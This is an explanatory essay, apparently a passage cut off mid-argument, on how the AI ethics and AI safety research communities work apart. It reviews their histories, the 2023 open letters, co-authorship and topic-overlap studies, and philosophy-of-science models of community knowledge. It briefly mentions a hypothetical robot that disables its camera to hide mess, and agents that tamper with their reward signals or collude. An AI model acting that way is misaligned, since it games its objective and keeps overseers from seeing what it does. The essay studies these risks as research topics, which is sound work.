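# What the separation between AI ethics and AI safety research cost in knowledge

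## Who are the AI ethics and AI safety communities, and how did they come to work apart?

Two groups of researchers study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). The AI ethics community works on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI, mostly in systems that companies and governments already use. Its main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). The AI safety community tries to prevent serious harm from capable AI systems. Its members worry that people will lose control of such systems, and some study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

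Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out that members of both communities object to the unconstrained spread of AI. But the two communities work largely apart, and since 2023 some of their best-known members have criticised each other in public. This separation may leave the communities knowing less or make their judgments less reliable.

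### The AI ethics community and *Gender Shades*

The AI ethics community took shape in the mid-2010s, in universities and AI companies. Roytburg and Miller trace its ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its members typically ask who a system works badly for and who is accountable for that. The community still draws on several disciplines. The *Proceedings of the Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), edited by Caliskan, Liao and colleagues, describes a meeting whose chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy.

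*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is a good example of the work. Joy Buolamwini, at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, at Microsoft Research, audited three commercial products that guess from a photograph of a face whether the person is male or female. They wanted to find separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

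Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of the other, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, compared with 4.4% and 7.4% of the old ones. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of these women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The portraits have steady lighting and fixed poses, so awkward photographs cannot explain the gap.

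An overall accuracy figure can hide a failure like this. A classifier might err on 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else. If darker-skinned women are 4.4% of the faces in a test set, it errs about 2.3% of the time overall and looks excellent. On the parliamentary set, where they are a larger share of the faces, the same classifier errs about 8% of the time.

Mislabeling a politician's portrait does little harm in itself. Buolamwini and Gebru were concerned about institutions acting on such errors. They note that American police face-recognition networks included at least 117 million people, that police were more likely to stop African Americans and run such searches on them, and that a confident misidentification could lead to a wrongful accusation. Their audit tested gender labels, not identification, so this last point relies on other people's research. But the reasoning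 is typical of the AI ethics community, whose members call it sociotechnical. They hold that harm comes from a system together with the people and institutions around it, so studying the model alone misses causes of harm.

### The AI safety community and *Concrete Problems*

*A guide to the AI tribes*, micheljusten's primer for new AI journalists, starts the history of the AI safety community around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued there for reaching superhuman AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky later came to think such a system would be dangerous by default, and in 2001 published a technical agenda for making one benevolent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another member, wrote the book *Superintelligence*. Much of the discussion moved to LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, and from there into effective altruism,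 a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

Effective altruism brought money to AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made AI risk an official cause in 2016 and has since given more than $530 million to the field, by micheljusten's count. It also funds the journalism centre where micheljusten works, as the guide discloses. AI ethics researchers depended more on universities and on the companies developing AI. Gebru worked for Microsoft when *Gender Shades* appeared and for Google afterwards.

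*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned the philosophical worry into a research programme. The researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, in which a system built for a task does something harmful that its designer did not intend. They sorted accidents by where the mistake enters.

The designer may write down the wrong objective. An office-cleaning robot, the paper's running example, might knock over a vase because the direct route is faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot cannot ask the owner about every stray object, so it has to learn that sweet wrappers are rubbish and phones are not. Finally, the objective may be correct but the learning may go wrong.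 The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

These problems were "concrete" because one could try a fix and see it fail. For example, an obvious remedy for side effects is to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, in proportion to the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state and the starting state. But the world also changes by itself, so this penalty gives the robot a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything too. A better version compares the present state with the one that would have come about had the robot done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues left the matter open and proposed experiments.

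"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence or other extreme scenarios, which tended to invite imprecise speculation. The paper also expressed strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy before turning to accidents as another class of problem.

### Harm and evidence

*Gender Shades* measures a disparity in products on sale, and the harm falls on an identifiable group of people. *Concrete Problems* treats harm as whatever the designer would not have wanted, and its evidence is mostly an argument about a mechanism. The argument doesn't require anyone to have built the robot. It is that any system that pursues an incomplete objective hard enough will damage what the objective leaves out, and that this gets worse as systems become more capable and autonomous.

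Both standards have a weakness. A researcher who waits for measured harm can say little about systems that do not exist yet. One who is satisfied with identifying a mechanism for harm still does not know how often it will operate, or whether a more ordinary failure will happen first.

The deeper disagreement is about whether to judge a system by its designer's intentions. Amodei and colleagues define accidents by those intentions, so when a system faithfully carries out an unjust purpose, no accident has occurred. AI ethics researchers, as Roytburg and Miller describe them, ask whose values and interests the objective represents. They would count the faithful system as a central case of harm. Researchers on the engineering side complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to model training.

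In 2018 the two research programmes were still publishing on similar enough problems that someone could have written a joint paper. If the vendors' training photographs were as skewed as the public test sets, then *Gender Shades* describes something very like the last problem on the *Concrete Problems* list, a system that performs badly, without warning, on inputs unlike its training data.

### From parallel work to open quarrel

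In 2020 Google dismissed Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. In his September 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier writes that Google dismissed her for warning about ever-larger language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots. The dismissal was a defining event for the AI ethics community. The January 2021 volume of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report* opened with a 20-page piece on how Google had treated her.

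Gebru's dispute was with her employer, and the AI safety community was not a party to it. The next year, seven senior staff who had left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, founded Anthropic. Both departures grew out of distrust of a large AI company. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research outside such companies, while the former OpenAI staff started another one, with Moskovitz among the early investors.

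The open quarrel dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signers called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (text reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 29 March 2023). According to Communications of the ACM, the signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign.

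The letter raised near-term concerns as well as far-future ones. Two of its four headline questions were about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and the other two were about nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control of civilisation. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were all real problems, but thought the letter misdescribed all three.

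The letter's drafters had also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four replied on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI are happening now and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business, in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, quoted a longer passage that is more mixed than the headlines were. In it, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, and said they had proposed these themselves, but they objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype"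 around them.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a much shorter text, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). This time the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The sentence contained nothing about bias, labour or surveillance. Critics responded in *Scientific American* by listing harms that were already happening, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers, and called the talk of human extinction imaginary.

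Not everyone took a side. Gebru and some Google DeepMind researchers signed a statement against AI harms circulated by Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser. VentureBeat quoted Nelson as saying that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, argue that such people are common and that the picture of two hostile camps is in many ways inaccurate. They describe overlapping communities with widespread goodwill. They also think the inaccurate picture is itself harmful, because people who agree with the other side keep quiet when they believe no one else in their community does.

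### The map in 2026

By late 2026 the public argument about AI no longer fits into two camps, and it did not quite fit in 2023. Schneier's essay already described "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China, alongside the "doomsayers" of AI safety and the "reformers" of AI ethics. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center distinguishes accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. It invited Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is close to the AI ethics community, to a public conversation among the three groups, along with someone from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and an advocate of technological progress.

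micheljusten's map, which runs to December 2025, has more on it. A "Tech Right" wants fast development and little regulation. The populist base of the Republican Party distrusts the technology companies. The AI ethics researchers, in this telling, have merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that dislikes AI products altogether and has added energy, water and copyright to its older concerns. That last description fits a mood on social media better than it fits a research community that still runs peer-reviewed conferences, and it comes from someone nearer the other side. Kapoor and Narayanan appear as a position without a tribe: AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity.

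The populists have grown since. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to concentrate power. They have mostly protested and voted against data centres, but have also carried out a few violent attacks. Conservative populists worry about workers, children and an unaccountable elite, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*.

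Power has become a common theme in both communities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (2026), published on 10 November, is subtitled "Power, Fracture, Resistance". Its 91 contributors write about who exercised power over AI during the year, where governance fell short and how communities pushed back. The first volume, published in June 2020, covered topics such as bias, jobs and disinformation. micheljusten reports that the AI safety community also broadened its concerns after 2023 to include mass job loss, the concentration of power through AI, and child safety. The two communities may have reached the subject of power without reading each other's work.

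### Separation, ignorance and dismissal

Separation means that the two communities share few authors, venues, citations and funders. It can be measured by counting, as Roytburg and Miller did with co-authorship. Ignorance means not knowing the other community's arguments. Counting doesn't reveal this, because a person can read the other community's work without collaborating with anyone in it. A better test is whether critics can state the view they attack in a form its holders would accept. Dismissal means giving another community's arguments or evidence little or no weight because of who offers them. It is the hardest of the three to establish from outside, because a curt rejection doesn't show whether the writer weighed the argument first.

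The episodes above show that the two communities could work separately without dismissing each other, and could have some contact and still disagree. Amodei and colleagues set fairness aside in 2016 but endorsed work on it. The pause letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper, but the paper's authors thought the letter went against their argument.

Mitchell's comments on the pause letter, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, are harder to judge. Mitchell said nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", which is a good objection on the merits because a pause needs a threshold. Mitchell also said the letter advanced a narrative that benefits the Future of Life Institute's supporters. This had some basis, since PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave the institute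 about €3.5 million in 2021, the largest donation on its list. Such an interest is a sensible reason to check the letter's claims more carefully, but not to dismiss them unchecked, and Mitchell's remark is compatible with either response.

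## How separate are the two communities when it is measured?

Roytburg and Miller made the first large count of who writes papers with whom. They started from 102,329 papers in the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Four are on machine learning, five are on natural language processing, and three are the specialist meetings FAccT, AIES and SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning). They left out preprints, the papers researchers post online before peer review, although a good deal of AI safety research appears only in that form.

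To find the relevant papers, they drew up 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "existential risk") and 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias", "predictive policing" and "labor rights"), and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. On a test set of 225 hand-labelled papers, this keyword search had a false positive rate of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. So they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. The model's decisions matched one human checker's on 109 of 120 papers and another's on 113.

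Roytburg and Miller used the language model only to choose which papers to keep, and they classified those papers by keyword. A paper that matches only safety keywords is "pure safety" (2,874 papers), one that matches only ethics keywords is "pure ethics" (2,959), and one that matches some of each is "mixed" (609). They labeled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had coauthored one.

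### What 83.1% means

Homophily is the share of collaborations that join members of the same group. In this network it is 83.1%, which sounds high, but it means little until one knows what the figure would be if researchers took no notice of the boundary. The network has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If a tie joined two of these people at random, the chance that both came from the same group would be

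$$\left(\frac{1233}{2236}\right)^2+\left(\frac{1003}{2236}\right)^2\approx 0.304+0.201=0.505$$

If ties formed at random, about 49.5% would cross the boundary between the two communities. Only 16.9% do, about a third as many.

Oddly, the overall figure is higher than the figure for either group: Roytburg and Miller report 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. An average of the two could not come out at 83.1%, but the overall figure isn't an average. A tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall total, while in the group figures it counts against both groups. Write $S$ for the number of safety–safety ties, $E$ for ethics–ethics ties and $X$ for cross ties. Then the group figures are $S/(S+X)$ and $E/(E+X)$, and the overall figure is $(S+E)/(S+E+X)$, which is always larger than both. The published numbers fit this exactly. A figure of 73.5% means 2.77 safety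 ties for every cross tie, 68.2% means 2.14 ethics ties for every cross tie, and

$$\frac{2.77+2.14}{2.77+2.14+1}\approx 0.831$$

The figures for each group also have different baselines. By chance, they would be about 38% for safety and 29% for ethics, the smaller group, so the 68.2% for ethics is at least as strong a sign of separation as the 73.5% for safety.

Roytburg and Miller checked their result against two null models, randomised versions of the network that show which patterns would appear by chance. One keeps every tie but reassigns the safety and ethics labels at random. The other keeps each author's number of co-authors but randomises who those co-authors are. Homophily in the real network was well above that in either model.

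Both null models leave in one source of inflation. The ties and the labels both come from papers, so writing a paper together pushes two people towards the same label. Suppose nobody belongs to any community, and each author writes two papers whose topics are decided by coin tosses. Two co-authors share one of those papers. If it is about safety, each of them has a three in four chance of a safety label. Half the time their other paper is also about safety, and when it isn't, the label could go either way. The two get the same label with probability $(3/4)^2+(1/4)^2=62.5\%$, even though nobody chose a co-author by community. The effect is weaker for people with many papers, and 83.1% is still well above 62.5%, but a fair baseline is probably somewhat higher than 50.5%.

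A comparison with other neighbouring specialisms would help more. Computer vision and machine translation researchers presumably also write mostly with others in their own field, and that isn't usually seen as a schism. Without a figure for fields like these, it's hard to tell whether 83.1% reflects a quarrel or ordinary specialisation.

### The researchers in the middle

Under these definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. The two can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have to be both, so homophily among pure authors would be 100% by definition. Since the network contains ties between safety and ethics authors, the calculation must have counted mixed authors as one or the other, probably according to which kind of keyword they matched more often.

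Roytburg and Miller class 2,328 of the 4,564 repeat authors, or 51%, as mixed. The 50.5% baseline still holds, since the published ratios imply that 55% of the ends of collaboration ties belong to the safety side, almost the same split as among the pure authors. But their claim that more than four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" can't be right if half of the people in the network have matched words from both lists.

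The count of 2,328 mixed authors, or 51%, probably overstates how many people do serious work in both fields. Among people with a single paper, only 9% are mixed. Those who publish more have more chances to match a stray keyword, and some of the keywords are very general. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", and the ethics list includes "transparency", "copyright" and "AI in healthcare". A fairness researcher who mentions the validation of a hiring tool in one abstract is therefore counted as mixed. Even so, the 51% is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two groups are completely separate.

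A second network, which links papers that share an author, supports the milder view of the separation. Homophily falls to 71.2% overall and is 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of safety papers' links are to papers outside safety. A fair number of researchers evidently write about safety with one team and about ethics with another. In the author network, these researchers may appear to connect the two teams only weakly, but each knows something about both subjects.

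### Distance, and dependence on a few people

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors, where a co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. (The share of cross ties is also 16.9%, by coincidence.) Roytburg and Miller take the lower figure to confirm the schism.

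Only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. By this measure, a typical ethics researcher is closer to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics. AI ethics is a loosely connected field, so part of the measured distance between the communities is distance within ethics. At three steps, however, ethics–safety pairs are the least connected, with 1.8% able to reach each other, compared with 2.3% of ethics pairs and 4.1% of safety pairs. By seven steps, the gap between ethics–safety pairs and the within-group average has shrunk to one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant.

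The 21.5% figure is also puzzling. Under random labels, a cross pair is no different from any other pair, so the expected figure should be the average over all pairs. The three published rates average about 18.6% when weighted by the sizes of the two pure groups. The most likely explanation is that the random labels were also given to mixed authors, who seem to be better connected than the rest. Cross pairs fall less than two points below 18.6%, compared with nearly five points below the published 21.5%. Roytburg and Miller's July 2026 version links to their code, so someone could check this explanation.

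Their most dramatic claim is that contact between the communities is fragile. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and once the 100 best-connected authors are gone, that share falls to zero. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange is tenuous and depends on a few individuals. Their own null models give much the same numbers:

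| Best-connected authors removed | Top 1%, real network | Top 1%, labels shuffled | Top 1%, ties redrawn | Top 5%, real network | Top 5%, labels shuffled | Top 5%, ties redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

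With shuffled labels, the "communities" are two random sets of people, and the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths between them. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have very many co-authors. Only about five percentage points have anything to do with safety and ethics. The fall to zero is close to a tautology, because removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removes the whole top 1% (about 46 of 4,564 people), and removed authors can't lie on any paths.

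The paper says the drop "far outpaces the decay in our null models", but the top 5%'s share fell less in the real network than in either null model. After 200 removals it had fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with redrawn ties. None of these percentages measures whether the two communities would lose touch, because a path that can't go through a famous author may go through an obscure one. Homophily rises slowly as the best-connected authors are removed, from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 removals and 90.7% after 400. In the published version, Roytburg and Miller cut the sentence about removing a small number of authors from the abstract but kept the claim in the body of the paper.

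Some of the result holds up. Researchers co-author with people in their own community far more often than they would if co-authors were paired at random, and within a few co-authorship links, they are harder to reach from the other community than from their own. But any large research network depends on a few highly connected researchers, and the connections between safety and ethics depend on them only slightly more than connections between two arbitrary groups do.

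### What the papers are about

Two communities could study the same things even if they shared no authors. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the subject matter of 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers are everything that AIES and FAccT had published since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

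The two researchers listed 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. If the reader assigned an ethics paper a risk from the safety list in the second pass, or the reverse, the two fields were working on something similar under different names. A single reader made all of these judgments, so we don't know how much another reader would have agreed.

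Some risks appeared almost entirely in one set of papers. Only the ethics papers dealt much with conflicts between different people's values, environmental inequity, software that manages workers, data collection without consent, or automated decisions with no means of appeal. Only the safety papers dealt much with agents that tamper with their own reward signals, systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI agents, or mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues goals of its own. Some methods were also used almost entirely by one group. Ethics researchers often include affected people as participants in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor language models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method ethics researchers had not adopted.

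Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

| Shared risk | Typical interest in ethics papers | Typical interest in safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems nobody can interpret | Explanations that an affected person can use | Understanding and controlling what happens inside the model |
| Misunderstood requirements and capabilities | Breakdowns in communication with users, and biases that emerge in use | Wrong specifications of what the system should do |
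| Poor benchmarks and irreproducible results | Fair and equitable outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and uncontrolled capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability over the system's life |
| Opaque training data | Where data came from, copyright and abusive content | Memorisation and generalisation |
| Data that differ from the training data | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
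| Malicious use | Jailbreaking, impersonation and unethical commands | Jailbreaking and other adversarial attacks |

The two fields overlap, but in most rows they study the same subject for different purposes. Tracing which parts of a network produce a refusal, for example, does not give a rejected loan applicant anything to use. The fields come closest to sharing a single problem when they study shifts in the data, where *Gender Shades* and *Concrete Problems* were already close to each other, and one experiment could measure both losses.

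The two sets of papers have also become more alike in wording. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and compared the lists year by year. Most of the change came from safety papers, which moved towards the average ethics paper, while ethics papers did not move towards the average safety paper in the same way. The researchers warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence by making all scientific prose sound the same. Such tools would probably affect both sides, so the uneven movement counts slightly against that explanation, unless safety researchers use them more. Another possible explanation is that the public now uses language models, so safety researchers who study them write more about people and less about simulated robots. They could do this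 without having read any ethics research.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a much wider gap. It analysed the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used language models to assign each paper one main subject. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and 94% relied on automated metrics.

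The definitions produce some of this contrast. Silva defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A study of how a jailbroken chatbot hurts a particular group of users would tend to count as ethics, even if its methods came largely from safety research. Silva acknowledges that the definitions were the main design decision. The figure for race is harder to explain this way, because research on whether a safeguard works equally well for different groups could still fit the definition of safety. Very few of the abstracts gave any sign that researchers had examined that question.

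### Are there really two communities?

All of these studies sort papers into ethics and safety before they measure anything, so they can't show that this is the right way to sort them. Bristow and colleagues think it isn't. They list questions that people in AI disagree on: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be quantified, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how much control anyone has over the direction of technology. The answers may correlate with the ethics-safety divide, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The two labels also leave out security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, and researchers outside rich countries.

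The usual description of the divide, as near-term against long-term concerns, has a similar defect. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term (2020)* points out that these terms combine several things, including when a problem will arise, what capabilities it requires and how severe it would be. These can vary independently, so a severe problem may arise soon and a modest one may last for decades. The paper also warns that the idea of two camps encourages researchers to make unfounded assumptions about what the other side believes. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* argues that no sharp disciplinary boundary should separate catastrophic harms from other harms. If that is right, the keyword lists reflect naming conventions as much as differences in subject.

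This objection is weaker against the network than against the labels, because people may rarely write papers across a boundary even if it is arbitrary. Bristow and colleagues themselves say that the two communities have different cultures and in many cases have not substantively interacted. But the objection does undermine the inference that people who seldom write together hold two opposed sets of views. One could test the two-camp picture more directly by having a program divide the network into clusters without using the labels, then checking how many clusters it finds and whether they match ethics and safety.

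Emily Bender, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, objected to the word "schism" in a July 2023 post called "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". She argued that a schism divides something that used to be whole, whereas the two communities had separate origins. She was not suggesting that they are closer than they look. Bristow and colleagues cite the post for the views that AI safety concerns are rooted in eugenics and contain nothing of value. Her historical objection seems sound, and the network data can't be used to rebut it because they begin in 2020.

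### Writing together and reading each other

Co-authorship can't reveal who reads whom, and it can exaggerate contact. A fairness specialist could contribute two paragraphs to a very large safety paper and gain dozens of ties across the two communities without either side learning much. Large papers also dominate the count, since twenty repeat authors on one paper produce 190 ties, about as many as 63 papers with three authors each. Roytburg and Miller reasonably chose co-authorship because citations are noisy and may be hostile, and they say that they measured social and institutional separation, not a complete lack of intellectual exchange.

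The two fields may have exchanged ideas in ways that a co-authorship network would miss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics researchers using autoencoders to look for bias in models, while safety researchers use them to find interpretable concepts inside models. Both fields also work on how to elicit people's values and build them into AI systems. But either field could have picked up these methods from general machine learning, so the overlap doesn't prove that one learned from the other.

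Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full texts of the papers and score how directly each one engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. They put 95.4% of the papers under "disengagement", one of their four modes of dealing with the divide, and only 163 under the other three. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the lowest engagement score means only that a paper never addresses the other field. A paper about helping a robot arm handle unfamiliar objects has little reason to mention predictive policing. Papers on the seven shared risks would make a better sample, because an author who writes about explanations or benchmarks and cites nothing from the other field has either overlooked work on the same subject or chosen to leave it out.

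## Why would separation make a research community's judgments less reliable?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom write papers together, and most of their papers never address the other field. This doesn't necessarily mean that either community knows less than it could, since botanists and astronomers seldom write together either, and neither science is worse for it. Whether separation reduces what a community knows or makes its judgments less reliable depends on how groups of researchers find and correct their mistakes. Philosophers of science disagree about this. Some think criticism from people with different assumptions is what makes science objective. Others have built models in which a community is more likely to reach the truth when its members hear less from one another.

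### Criticism from people who don't share an assumption

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that scientists can achieve objectivity only as a community. Data support a conclusion only when combined with background assumptions. An engineer whose face classifier gets 98% of a test set right may conclude that it works, but she is assuming that the test faces resemble the faces it will be used on. Even if she is careful, she may never notice this assumption because all her colleagues share it. Someone with a reason to doubt it is more likely to notice it. For this reason, according to Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science*, communities with varied background assumptions have greater potential for objectivity.

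A community can hold varied views and still ignore its critics, so Longino set four conditions. The community must have recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. It must also show uptake, which means that its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Critics and the people they criticise must share some public standards, or they will have nothing to appeal to. Finally, members must have "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. A view shouldn't prevail because its supporters have more money or power, but equality is tempered because some people know more about a subject than others.

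A research community can take up a criticism without accepting it, as long as it responds with a good reason rather than by pointing out who the critic associates with.

A community can meet all four conditions internally and still go wrong. Its conferences may have strict reviewers and lively arguments, but if everyone there shares an assumption, nobody will argue about it. On Longino's account, separation does harm when it removes the people who would question such assumptions. Botanists have no opinion about astronomers' assumptions, so astronomers lose little by working apart from them. AI ethics and AI safety researchers, by contrast, often study the same language models and have strong opinions about each other's assumptions.

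Shared standards are probably the hardest condition for these two communities to meet, because AI ethics researchers tend to ask for evidence of measured harm, while AI safety researchers often accept a plausible mechanism for harm. A critic who appeals to only one of these standards may get no answer because the other side doesn't see why the criticism matters.

Some feminist philosophers object that Longino's rules admit any opinion whose holders follow them, including sexist opinions. Her defenders consider this openness a strength. A bigger limitation here is that her account describes how a community can fail but not how much less reliable its judgments become.

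### Dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) illustrates a related problem with an imagined case. The chemists of 1787 are choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. At first, the evidence gives the phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's theory 0.49. Lavoisier then does an experiment that reverses these figures, and soon every chemist in Europe has switched to his theory. Each of them has behaved rationally, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because nobody is left to work on a theory that is almost as likely to be true.

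In his main model, $N$ chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, and they have two methods. If $n$ of them use method $i$, it succeeds with probability $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$. Here $p_i$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and $k$ is how quickly extra people help. At most one method can succeed. The chance that somebody finds the structure is then highest when the number using method 1 is

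$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}$$

Suppose there are 100 chemists, with $k=0.05$, $p_1=0.6$ and $p_2=0.3$. The best division is 57 on method 1 and 43 on method 2, which gives an 83% chance of success. If everyone uses the better method, the chance is only 60%.

Chemists who each pick the better method will all pick method 1. Kitcher argued that less noble motives can help. If the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, some will move to the less crowded method. With the numbers above, they settle at 72 on method 1 and 28 on method 2, which gives an 81% chance of success. Kitcher thought that stubbornness, personal loyalties and political commitments might have the same effect.

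Having two research communities with different loyalties could therefore be a good way to divide the work. But the chemists all have an 83% chance of learning the structure only if each group hears and believes the other's answer. If the 57 chemists using method 1 never hear the other group's answer, or refuse to believe it, their own chance is 57%, slightly worse than if the other 43 had joined them.

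The chemists also need to know what everyone else is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes a later model, by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, in which scientists have limited information about other people's projects and no longer divide the work well. Separated groups might easily do the same work twice and leave other work undone.

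### When hearing less helps

Kitcher's model leaves out how one researcher's results change another's mind. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman argued that sharing results can do damage. Suppose four medical researchers know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both researchers get unlucky results, which are 40% likely if it is better and 60% likely if it is worse.

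Each of these results multiplies a researcher's odds on the new treatment by two thirds. Once all four have heard both results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment has dropped from 0.66 to 0.46, so they all use the old one. They then learn nothing more about the new treatment, so the mistake is permanent. The chance of two such results is $0.4\times0.4=16\%$. If the optimist had known only her own result, her confidence would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

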